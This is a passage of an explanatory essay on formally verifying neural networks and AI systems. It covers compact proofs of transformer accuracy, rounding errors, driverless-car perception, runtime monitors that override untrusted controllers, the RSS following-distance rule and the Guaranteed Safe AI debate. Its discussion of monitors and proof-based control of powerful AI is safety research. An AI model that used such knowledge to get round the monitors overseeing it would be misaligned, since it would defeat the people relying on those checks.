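Bound propagation uses very little insight into what a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether understanding a network leads to shorter proofs. They used mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned.

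Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and the networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower bound on accuracy over all inputs, rather than robustness around one input.

The network has only $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so one possible proof is to run it on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations, and each additional number in the list multiplies the number of inputs by 64.

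The networks all used the same method. They attend much more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copy whatever they attend to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues also proved that if such a network is right on certain simplified lists with at most three different numbers, it must be right on the full list. A proof that uses these facts needs only $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer, and still guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%.

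Further reductions in computation lowered the guaranteed accuracy much more. A proof based on the full explanation took $2^{21}$ operations but guaranteed only 70.2% accuracy. Leaving out one mathematical trick reduced this to 34.9% for the same number of operations, and some of the 102 strategies they tried guaranteed practically nothing. The networks themselves were equally accurate throughout, but the proofs differed in how much of that accuracy they could establish.

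The loss comes from the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out, because a proof must allow for the most damage they could do. For example, the network multiplies four matrices to determine what to attend to, and the product is very close to a simple pattern. Replacing the product with that pattern causes only a small error. Simplifying each matrix separately would take less computation, but the proof must then allow for four errors that reinforce each other in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee worthless. This happened in a single-layer network, and Gross and colleagues expect it to be a problem in larger ones too.

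Later work has mostly extended the idea to other small problems. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network, since a better explanation yields a tighter bound or a shorter proof. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have obtained meaningful bounds for transformers that do modular addition (as on a clock face) and related operations. It identifies writing the proofs by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models.

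AI agents might remove that bottleneck, as they did for proofs about C libraries. But the compounding errors don't come from a shortage of labour, so agents might not fix them. If nobody finds a compact explanation of why the errors cancel out in a particular network, that may be because none exists.

### Exact proofs and inexact arithmetic

Most verification algorithms treat a network as a formula over the real numbers, but a processor rounds the result of almost every operation. A property proved for the formula may therefore not hold for the running network.

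A single unit is enough to see this. Take

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 2^{24}) - 2^{24}, \qquad 0 \le x \le 1.5.$$

In exact arithmetic $y = x$, so $y$ is never more than 1.5. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers have 24 significant bits, so just above $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$ they can represent only even whole numbers. For $x = 1.5$ the processor rounds 16,777,217.5 to 16,777,218, the nearest number available, then subtracts $2^{24}$ and returns 2.

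Few networks contain weights like that, and rounding errors are normally tiny. These errors matter when an input puts the network's output very close to the limit that the property sets. That will rarely happen by chance, but someone who wants to break a certified network can search for such inputs or supply a network designed to have them.

The verifiers use floating-point arithmetic too, because exact fractions would make them at least ten times slower. Reluplex estimated its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recomputed its equations if the error exceeded one in a million. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness.

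The competition's organisers faced the same problem when deciding which counterexamples to accept. In earlier years they had allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 they ran each counterexample on one fixed version of standard software. If a counterexample missed the required output by less than 0.0001, they neither penalised the tool nor let the counterexample overrule another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that borderline cases still depend on the implementation.

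This gap can in principle be closed with more work, because floating-point arithmetic follows exact rules and a proof can account for the rounding. PyRAT's developers say that the tool already does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. But rounding depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers, which may vary across hardware and software libraries. The guarantee therefore has to specify the hardware and libraries it covers, just as the Signal proof applies to one compiled version of libsignal.

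Assurers also have less reason to trust these verifiers than a proof assistant, because most of the competing tools report a verdict without a checkable proof. The organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with one from α,β-CROWN and none from Vibecheck. The organisers would like to require checkable proofs eventually.

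### Networks trained to be easy to verify

We can't tell from NP-completeness at what size networks become difficult to verify, or whether a particular network is difficult. The competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, much as in the hardness proof. Four tools solved all of them, with about 100 seconds for each.

The theorem also applies to a given network and doesn't address whether another network could do the same job and be easier to check. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more units that could be on or off, which makes the same property harder to prove. The difficulty of verification therefore depends partly on how the network represents its function, which developers can influence during training.

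One way to make a network easier to verify is to compute bounds during training and penalise the network when they are loose. Six image classifiers in the competition were trained this way. Before the competition, their designers ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It settled 95% of the 60,000 cases. That is a good result for networks with far more units than ACAS Xu, and no one could have predicted it from the NP-completeness theorem alone.

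The method has a drawback, as the following figures for three of the networks show. All three classify small photographs into ten categories. "Provably correct" means that the network classifies an image correctly and α,β-CROWN proved that no permitted change to the image alters the answer.

| Network | Permitted change per pixel, out of 255 | Correct | Provably correct | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
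| Standard width | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

The wider network is slightly more accurate, but α,β-CROWN left more than twice as many cases undecided for it. The verifier left hardly any undecided for the network trained for larger changes, but that network misclassifies more than 40% of ordinary images.

Verifying networks like these is always possible in principle. Where guarantees are missing, it is because verification takes too much computation in practice, and the amount needed varies enormously between networks. For ACAS Xu, an assurer can already promise that the networks satisfy the properties that passed, in exact arithmetic and over the stated input ranges. For a larger network, the best time to consider verification is before training, just as it was best to consider it before choosing the programming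 style of the Airbus software. The developers then have to decide how much accuracy they would give up for a proof, which complexity theory can't determine.

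## Driverless perception and requirements that cannot be written as a formula

The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers, each with a clear physical meaning, so "the intruder is directly ahead" can easily be written as a range of angles and distances. A driverless car's cameras produce images, in which no single number means anything by itself. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million brightness values, each between 0 and 255, so there are about $10^{4{,}300{,}000}$ possible images.

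Specifying what the network should do with each image is harder than covering that many inputs. Claude's proofs about C libraries covered far more.

### A theorem about pedestrians

Suppose engineers want to prove that a camera system detects every pedestrian. Let $f$ be the network and let $P$ be the set of images that show a pedestrian. The theorem would be

$$\text{for all } x \text{ in } P, \quad f(x) = \text{pedestrian}.$$

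The network file supplies a formula for $f$, but nobody has one for $P$, so there is no theorem to prove yet.

Engineers could define $P$ by a collection of photographs that people have labelled. The collection is finite, so checking the network against it is only a test. The labels may also be wrong. Training sets are so large that developers often have another AI system label them, and Bloomfield and Rushby don't count such data as high quality. If engineers instead used a second network to define $P$, the theorem would show only that the two networks agree.

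A simulator is more promising. Let $P$ contain every image that a simulated camera produces as simulated people walk through simulated streets. A prover could in principle work with this definition. But the theorem would cover only the people and streets programmed into the simulator, and might not cover someone carrying a mattress across the road in the rain.

Even with a perfect definition of a pedestrian, a camera system could not always detect one correctly, because different scenes can produce the same image. A life-size photograph on the back of a van can look exactly like a person, and a child behind a parked car may not appear in the image at all. A guarantee that the system will detect every pedestrian and never report one who isn't there is therefore unavailable in principle. A system could avoid missing anyone by reporting a pedestrian in every image, but then the car would never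 move.

A weaker claim, such as "detects every pedestrian in plain view within 80 metres", avoids the problem of the hidden child. It still lacks a formal specification, though someone might write one. They would have to decide whether "pedestrian" includes a wheelchair user or a driver with one foot out of the car, and then express that decision in terms of pixels. A hand-written detector would need the same definition, so the difficulty doesn't come from neural networks.

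Some parts of perception are easier to define. A lane marking is a painted line of roughly known width and shape, and Bloomfield and Rushby mention work that verifies properties of lane detection. They add that engineers can detect lanes without machine learning. These two facts are probably connected, because people turn to machine learning mostly for tasks they can't define.

### Robust and wrong

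Provers can already handle local robustness. For an image $x$ and a permitted change $\varepsilon$ to each pixel, it requires that

$$\text{for all } x' \text{ with } |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ at every pixel } i, \quad f(x') = f(x).$$

This formula compares the network's output on an image with its output on slightly altered versions of that image, so it can be written without defining a pedestrian. For the same reason, it does not show that the label is right, and a network that labels every image "empty road" satisfies it everywhere. If a network mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, a robustness proof shows that it will keep making that mistake when the pixels change slightly.

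The permitted changes are also much smaller than those between consecutive video frames. Networks in the 2026 competition typically had to tolerate changes of 2 or 8 out of 255. When a dark coat moves one pixel to the left against a bright sky, the pixel values along its edge can change by 200. The proof about the first frame then doesn't cover the second, although a person would say that both show the same thing.

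Bloomfield and Rushby want accurate perception, and they write that "robustness is not the topic we really care about". They also point out that the methods for guaranteeing robustness have not scaled to the object detector of a self-driving car. Robustness is still worth having, because attackers can make an image classifier fail with changes too small for people to notice.

### Proofs about models and machines in the world

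Two philosophers argued in the 1980s that no proof about a program can guarantee what a physical system will do. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) opens with a false alarm from October 1960, when an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up the rising moon, which the system's designers had not allowed for.

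Cantwell Smith's explanation is that designers work only with a model of the world, which leaves most of it out, and write the specification in the model's terms. A proof can show that the program meets the specification, but not that the model fits the world. The computer then acts in the world, including the parts the model leaves out, such as the moon.

James Fetzer made a related argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, published in Communications of the ACM in 1988. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove things about it. A program running on a machine is a physical process, and people can learn how it behaves only by observing it. Fetzer concluded that "program verification" confuses the two. Ten computer scientists wrote an angry letter to the journal calling the article ill-informed and dangerous.

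Fetzer's argument is correct but proves less than it seems to, because all engineering mathematics has the same limit. An engineer who calculates that a bridge will hold has proved something only about idealised beams. People still rely on the calculation because others have tested the actual steel and the engineer has added a margin for error. The seL4 team likewise assumed that the hardware works, so its guarantee stays within the limit Fetzer describes.

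Fetzer's argument applies equally to an Airbus and a driverless car, so it can't explain why useful proofs exist for one and not the other. A proof's usefulness depends on whether engineers can check how well its model fits reality. A processor has a limited set of instructions with exact descriptions, so engineers can test each instruction millions of times and reuse the results for every program. They have no exact description of pedestrians to test.

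### Specifying the car instead of the camera

Some researchers in formal methods suggest first specifying what the whole car must do, for example keep a minimum distance from every object, and then working out what the perception system has to deliver for the car to do it. This may be much less than a correct label for everything.

An accident in Arizona in March 2018 shows why labels may matter less than they seem to. An Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. Bloomfield and Rushby list what its sensors had made of the victim:

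| Seconds before impact | Classification | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | radar |
| 5.2 | other | lidar |
| 4.2 | vehicle | lidar |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | lidar |
| 2.6 | bicycle | lidar |
| 1.5 | unknown | lidar |
| 1.2 | bicycle | lidar |

(Lidar measures distances with laser light.) The car had detected something for over five seconds, but its software kept changing the object's classification and so never determined where it was heading. To keep its distance, the car only needed to detect that something solid was moving into its path, not identify it as a pedestrian.

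A specification derived from the whole car might therefore be "report the position of every solid object taller than 30 centimetres within 140 metres, with an error of at most 10%". This is far more exact than "detect every pedestrian", but it still describes the street rather than the pixels, so a proof would also need a model of the street and of how the sensors respond to it.

A model of other drivers is hard to get right. If it lets them do anything, some of them can always cause a crash, and the verifier will report only that. If it restricts them, the proof doesn't cover the behaviour it rules out. One proposal is to have software work out the weakest assumptions under which the car is safe, and then have the car check during the drive that they still hold. Researchers have made this work in simple cases. Another proposal is to infer a specification from labelled data, but then somebody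 has to judge whether that specification is right.

### A monitor that doesn't trust the controller

Engineers can also move the guarantee to a different component. A runtime monitor is a simple component that checks a complex one during operation and overrides it when a safety condition is about to fail. Lui Sha and colleagues developed a well-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. Sha's standard example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

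Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain part of the airspace, a so-called geofence. Suppose a delivery drone is flying straight towards such a fence at speed $v$, with distance $x$ left. The system has four parts:

1. The untrusted controller flies the drone. It can be a neural network of any size, and nobody proves anything about it. The only assumption is that the motors can't accelerate the drone by more than $a = 5$ m/s², whatever the controller commands.
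2. The verified fallback is a short program that brakes. Engineers establish that it slows the drone by at least $b = 4$ m/s² in any wind in which the drone may fly.
3. The safe envelope is the set of states from which the fallback can still stop the drone in time, namely those with $x \ge v^2/2b$. At 20 m/s the drone needs 50 metres.
4. The switching rule runs every $T = 0.1$ seconds. It works out where the drone would be at the next check if the controller accelerated towards the fence as hard as possible. If that state is still inside the envelope, the controller stays in charge. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

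As a formula, the controller may continue as long as

$$x - vT - \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 \;\ge\; \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b}.$$

At 20 m/s, the drone can travel at most 2.03 metres and reach at most 20.5 m/s before the next check. It needs 52.53 metres to stop from 20.5 m/s, so the monitor takes over once less than about 54.6 metres remain.

The safety proof is an induction, like the one for a sorting routine. The drone starts inside the envelope. If the controller stays in charge, even its worst command leaves the drone inside at the next check. If the fallback takes over, the drone is still inside, and braking keeps it there. So the drone never crosses the fence, and the proof holds for every controller, including one that is faulty or that an attacker has taken over. The attacker must not be able to reach the monitor or the brakes, so engineers have to isolate these from everything else.

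A monitor has drawbacks too. It will sometimes interrupt a controller that was about to turn away from the fence, much as a sound verifier raises false alarms. The drone also can't fly fast near the fence, even when that would be safe.

### A stopping-distance rule with numbers

The same reasoning applies to a car following another car. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). One rule sets the minimum distance a car must keep from the car in front. Others cover cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and evasive action.

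The distance rule considers the worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at $b_f$. The rear car takes a response time $\rho$ to react, and may even be accelerating at $a$ until then. After that it brakes at a rate of at least $b_r$. If their speeds are $v_f$ and $v_r$, the rear car needs a gap of

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

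or no gap at all if this comes out negative. The first three terms are the distance that the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is the distance that the front car travels.

Suppose that both cars are driving at 30 m/s (67 miles per hour). Let the response time be half a second, the acceleration 3 m/s², the front car's braking 8 m/s² and the rear car's braking 4 m/s². Then

$$d = 15 + 0.4 + 124.0 - 56.3 \approx 83 \text{ metres}.$$

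Behind a stationary object the last term disappears, and the car needs 139 metres.

The required gap depends heavily on the assumed braking figures. If the rear car can also count on braking at 8 m/s², the gap falls from 83 metres to 21. Assuming weak braking leaves such a long gap that other drivers will keep moving into it, and the car has to drop back each time. But if the assumed braking is too strong for a wet road, the theorem is useless there. Choosing the figures is an empirical matter, and partly a political decision about how much traffic should slow down for safety.

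RSS guarantees that a car that follows its rules won't cause a collision, and that there will be no collisions if everybody follows them. A car that follows them can still be hit from behind by a driver who doesn't.

### What the proof takes from the sensors

All the numbers in the formula describe the actual street, but the car has only its sensors' estimates of them. Suppose the sensors overestimate distances by 10% and report a gap of 85 metres. The rule requires 83, so the monitor does nothing. The true gap is 77 metres. If the front car now brakes as hard as it can, the rear car in the worst case hits it at about 25 kilometres per hour, even though the measured gap satisfied the rule.

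An error with a known limit is easy to allow for. If the car never overestimates distances by more than 10%, it can require a reported gap of 91.5 metres, and the proof holds again. But the proof then depends on the 10% limit, which nobody can prove for a learned perception system. If the system misses an object entirely, no margin helps, because the monitor never applies the rule to that object.

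Bloomfield and Rushby base their classification on this dependence. They separate a local model, which records what is currently around the car, from a domain model, which describes how things move. RSS is a human-written domain model, so engineers can check it in the usual ways. In a driverless car, the local model usually comes from machine learning, and they write that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model".

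They call a system "assuredly guarded" if its monitor uses no machine learning. The drone qualifies because a conventional navigation system supplies its position. A car whose monitor applies RSS to the output of a neural network is "unassuredly guarded", no matter how rigorous the proof about the rule is.

It is unclear whether a car's monitor could work with simpler sensors. Many cars already have automatic emergency braking, some of it without machine learning. In tests by the American Automobile Association, these systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. They also brake abruptly, so the main system has to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger them. However, a car can do little in the last second except brake or swerve, so a monitor may not need to understand every way an accident can begin. Bloomfield and Rushby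 say they are torn between crude monitors that engineers can assure and sophisticated ones that they can't.

Another option is to use several different perception systems and hope that they rarely fail together. The RSS paper proposes this for its own sensing problem. But Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no feasible test can show that the systems fail independently, the same obstacle that Butler and Finelli saw in flight software.

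Testers can still use the conditional proof to decide what to measure. Suppose that perception error exceeds its 10% limit at most once in a million hours. Then, if the braking assumptions hold, the car breaks the distance rule no more often than that. By the zero-failure rule, testers would need three million hours without such an error to support that rate, which a fleet of 4,500 cars driving ten hours a day would log in about ten weeks. But the errors are hard to notice, because a car that misses an object doesn't register the miss, so testers need a better record of what was on the road.

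Changing the task can make assurance easier. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an autonomous shuttle bus could run on its own isolated track instead of sharing the road with cars and pedestrians. The bus would then not need sophisticated perception, and engineers could assure a simple monitor for it. Like Airbus's choice of a programming style that suits proof, this has the drawback of restricting the design, and most people want a bus that can use ordinary roads.

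### A closed freeway lane

On November 5, 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic in San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo updated its software that day to reduce the risk of entering closed lanes. Three days later, three more of its cars drove into freeway lanes closed off with cones, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

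On November 11 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere. Waymo later recalled all 4,488 of its cars over 11 incidents since the beginning of October, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

None of the 11 involved a collision or an injury, so they don't count against Waymo in its crash statistics. Bloomfield and Rushby would have developers track events of this kind as "safety performance indicators", which are violations of lesser claims, such as keeping a metre away from pedestrians. Too many violations suggest that the argument for the main safety claim has a gap.

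Could a formal rule set have covered the closures? The RSS distance rule might not have objected at all. A car can drive the whole length of a closed lane and keep a safe distance from every cone, worker and truck. The rule set would need an additional rule, which is easy to write. If $C(t)$ is the set of lanes closed at time $t$, the rule is

$$\text{for all } t, \quad \text{lane}(t) \notin C(t).$$

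The difficulty is knowing $C(t)$. For planned roadworks, a highway authority could publish a list, and a monitor could keep the car out of each listed closure without using the cameras. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) describes an earlier series of incidents in California and Arizona in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Such a list might have helped there. But a list is wrong whenever a crew starts early or the police close a lane after a crash. The car then has to recognise the closure from cones, signs and parked vehicles, and nobody has a formula for those either.

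Waymo explained the earlier incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The report states that a car might enter a construction zone because it wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. A formal rule would help with the first cause. If the car has detected that a lane is closed, a monitor can check that it stays out, and designers can decide in advance which hazards justify an exception. The rule would not help with the second cause, because the monitor can't apply it to a closure the car hasn't detected.

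The filing doesn't show how often each cause contributed. The November recall documents, as Wilkins quotes them, describe the cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again covers both causes. The published record is therefore not enough to tell how many of the 11 incidents a formal rule would have prevented.

A strict rule would also be wrong in some cases. Police officers sometimes direct traffic through a closed lane, so the rule needs an exception for them, and the car then has to recognise an officer and understand the gestures. Waymo issued a separate recall over this kind of situation. One of its cars had followed an officer's directions, something then temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A rule could have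 stated that an order to stop remains in force until the officer gives another one, but somebody would have had to think of it before the collision, and a proof about the other rules wouldn't reveal that it was missing.

At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for closed lanes and had removed freeway driving from its service in the meantime. A rule to stay off the freeway can be checked with only a map and the car's position, like the drone's fence, so engineers could build a simple monitor for it and prove that the monitor works, assuming the map and position are right. Sataua reports that to get back on California's freeways, Waymo has to show regulators that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones. That is a claim about perception, so for now the evidence will have to come mainly from testing.

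## The proposal for guaranteed safe AI and the dispute over world models

The safety proof for a driverless car's following distance relies on a small model of the world, in which cars have positions, speeds and braking rates. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building far larger models, so that engineers could prove what an AI system will or won't do to patients, power grids or the climate. Seventeen researchers wrote it, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known figures in AI, and Clark Barrett, who had worked on Reluplex. The paper calls a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a proof that the system never causes a certain kind of harm, or an upper limit on the probability that it does.

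Critics replied that nobody can model the world well enough to provide such guarantees. The two sides often argue about different problems, partly because the proposal covers everything from a computer login to the stability of the climate.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

A guarantee of this kind has three components. The world model predicts how the AI's output will affect the world outside the computer. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks that the predicted outcomes meet the specification and produces a proof or a bound that other people can check. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier can examine each output before anyone acts on it.

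Suppose an AI controls the pressure in a chemical reactor, which has levels from 0 to 10. The specification is that the pressure must not reach level 10 before the run ends at level 0. According to the world model, the AI's commands lower the pressure by one level each minute with probability 3/4, and otherwise it rises by one. The verifier needs a risk score $V$ for every level. The score must never be negative, must be at least 1 at level 10, and must not be expected to rise from one minute to the next. The score at the start is then an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching level 10, since reaching it would contribute at least 1 times that probability to the expected score. In this case $V(k) = 3^{k-10}$ works, because

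$$\tfrac14 \cdot 3^{k+1-10} + \tfrac34 \cdot 3^{k-1-10} = 3^{k-10}\left(\tfrac34 + \tfrac14\right) = 3^{k-10}.$$

From level 2, the bound is $3^{-8}$, or about 1 in 6,600. Finding a suitable score for a real reactor could be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so no one needs to trust the AI that found it.

The proof is correct, but the 3/4 it assumes may be wrong. If the pressure actually rises with probability 0.3 instead of 0.25, the chance of reaching level 10 is about 1 in 1,100, six times the guaranteed limit.

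Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows the lowest and highest grades for each component and one in between.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with all assumptions implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
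| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 5: automated attacks guided by the system's internal states | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier can measure how much of the system's behaviour it has not covered. A single system can combine models of different levels, such as an exact model of its own sensors and a much rougher one of the people around it. The rough model might simply list everything those people could do, and the verifier would then have to approve the system for every possibility listed.

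### Why AI would do most of the work

Writing such models and proofs by hand was impractical in 2024. Dalrymple and colleagues expected language models to write world models as programs that people can read, suggest specifications, and look for cases where two specifications conflict. Other AI systems would find the proofs. Those systems could be trained only on mathematics and computer science and interact only with a proof checker, which would limit the harm they could do.

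The prediction about proofs has held up well, given how far the cost of software proofs fell in 2026. The paper's argument about world models is more general. An AI that could threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require predicting the world accurately. So if AI becomes that dangerous, accurate world models must be possible.

This argument is clever but hasty. A plan can be very dangerous even if it works only half the time, but a safety guarantee can't rest on a model that is wrong that often. The AI's knowledge might also be spread across billions of parameters, in a form that no expert can audit.

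The year before, Tegmark and Omohundro had made a more sweeping proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They called proof the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They reasoned that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible.

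Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to build proof checkers into machines. Software would carry a proof that it meets its specification, an idea George Necula introduced in 1998 as proof-carrying code. Processors would not run code without a valid proof, and drones and laboratory equipment would not operate without one. They don't expect powerful systems of this kind to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover how to do a task and then rewrite its method as ordinary code with a proof attached, while people, with AI's help, kept control of the specification.

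They apply this to a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. The AI that designs molecules would produce only provably safe ones for humans. If that failed, the DNA synthesiser, the drones and each processor running the AI would still need a proof of its own before it could operate.

### A DNA synthesiser that refuses orders

A DNA synthesiser makes a DNA molecule with a given sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. Dalrymple and colleagues propose two different guarantees for it. They list synthesisers that provably cannot make "certain pathogens" among the easier early targets. In a longer example, they call for a system that rejects every sequence that could be used to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health, and accepts sequences with beneficial uses.

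The narrow guarantee starts from a list $L$ of forbidden sequences. The theorem would be

$$\text{for all orders } x \text{ and all } w \text{ in } L, \quad \text{if } x \text{ contains } w, \text{ the machine refuses } x.$$

This is a claim about the code of a matching program, and AI agents that can verify a compression library should be able to verify a text search. The specification must also require the machine to accept orders that contain nothing on the list, because otherwise a machine that refuses every order would satisfy it.

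Securing the hardware is harder, because someone could replace the program or feed the synthesiser instructions directly. The machine therefore has to detect tampering, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention sensors that erase a device's secret keys when anyone interferes with it. Biologists will also want to add to the list, so Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a second layer of verified rules that control who may change the first, for instance by a specified voting procedure. The theorem covers only the orders the machine accepts, not the molecules it makes, because the chemistry occasionally inserts a wrong letter.

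An exact list of DNA sequences is too narrow, because many different sequences encode the same protein. Engineers can widen the rule to cover every sequence that encodes a listed protein or a similar one. The wider rule still depends only on properties of text, so a prover can handle it, but the machine will refuse more harmless orders, including some from vaccine researchers.

What people actually want is much stronger:

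$$\text{for every } x \text{ the machine makes and every use } u, \quad \text{harm}(x, u) \le h.$$

Nobody has a formula for $\text{harm}(x,u)$, which depends on what the molecule does inside a body and on what somebody decides to do with it. Botulinum toxin is one of the most lethal poisons known, but doctors also inject it to treat muscle spasms. Read literally, the longer example would require the machine to both reject and accept its sequence. The example also includes the option of keeping the risk below a conservative limit, which avoids the contradiction, but someone would then have to estimate the risk of sequences that no biologist has studied.

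A proof about one synthesiser also doesn't cover another built without the check. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this, so they call for global standards that all powerful hardware must meet.

### Incomplete rules and missing data

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the strong version of the DNA claim is hopeless in the near term. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. In Dickson's view, the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect someone is to simulate the virus and the whole body over a period of years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

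Part of the difficulty is the cost of computing. Simulating every cell in a body for one year would take nearly $10^{18}$ times as much computing as that experiment, even if human cells were equally simple. If the amount of simulation a budget buys doubled every year, closing the gap would take about 60 years. But more computing doesn't help where the model is missing because nobody knows the rules to simulate. Biologists may yet find those rules.

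Dickson's next objection is that simulating a body requires data about what is in that body at the start. Google scientists had recently mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would require 1.4 million petabytes. Collecting such data for one volunteer is a practical difficulty, but a guarantee about everyone a virus might infect would require complete measurements of people not yet born, which are unavailable in principle.

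Dalrymple and colleagues had partly conceded this in a footnote. They wrote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that one cannot deduce from physics alone.

Dickson also objects, much as Fetzer did, that proofs are about symbols, not the world. The software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars had a formal guarantee against certain internal faults. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even a perfect software proof would have left the other 80%. This is a limit in principle, but it applies to all engineering.

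An older version of the objection is that the next revision of physics could make a safety proof irrelevant, a worry that *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer. Current theories are extremely accurate within known limits, so the specification can require the system to stay within those limits. The safety of a DNA synthesiser is unlikely to depend on an undiscovered law of gravity, but it could depend heavily on an undiscovered property of a virus.

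### A model can be vague and still be right

Nora Ammann, one of the seventeen authors, responded to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Her main reply is that the model behind a safety guarantee must be sound but can be far from exact. If the safety limit is 50 degrees, for example, a model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 is enough. Such a model is an over-approximation, like the intervals in Astrée.

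In the reactor example, suppose engineers don't know the exact probability that the pressure rises, but know that it is at most 0.3. The score $V(k) = (7/3)^{k-10}$ is not expected to rise for any probability in that range. From level 2, it gives a bound of about 1 in 880, which is more than seven times as high as the original bound but holds for any probability up to 0.3.

The same reply applies to much of the objection about data. Engineers can often measure a range that includes the starting state, which is enough for a bound, though not for an exact prediction. The defenders also accept guarantees that fall short of certainty, such as a proof that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. Ammann thinks Dickson offers a false choice between perfect proofs and mere estimates.

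If the model is wrong anyway, a runtime monitor can detect that events no longer match its predictions and switch control to a backup. As with the drone, the verifier then has to cover only a short period ahead. Ammann adds that the approach has current or near-future uses in passenger aviation, railways and driverless cars.

These replies are convincing for reactors and aircraft, and Dickson is wrong to suggest that engineers must simulate everything in detail before they can prove anything. But the replies do not resolve the main difficulty with new DNA sequences. A model can always be made sound by making it vague enough, just as a verifier is sound if it rejects everything. A synthesiser that accepted only sequences that laboratories have handled safely for decades would have a very reliable model, but it would refuse almost all new research. A useful model has to clear many unfamiliar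 sequences without ever clearing a dangerous one, and nobody knows how to build such a model.

The monitor helps less here too. It works for a reactor because the pressure passes through levels 7, 8 and 9 before it reaches 10, which gives the backup time to act. If a synthesiser makes a dangerous virus that the model predicted would be harmless, the first observation that contradicts the model may come only when someone gets sick.

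Ammann's own example also shows how easily an accurate model can be mistaken for a sound one. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulator that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulator was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but Ammann notes that it had no certified limit on its error.

### How wrong the model may be

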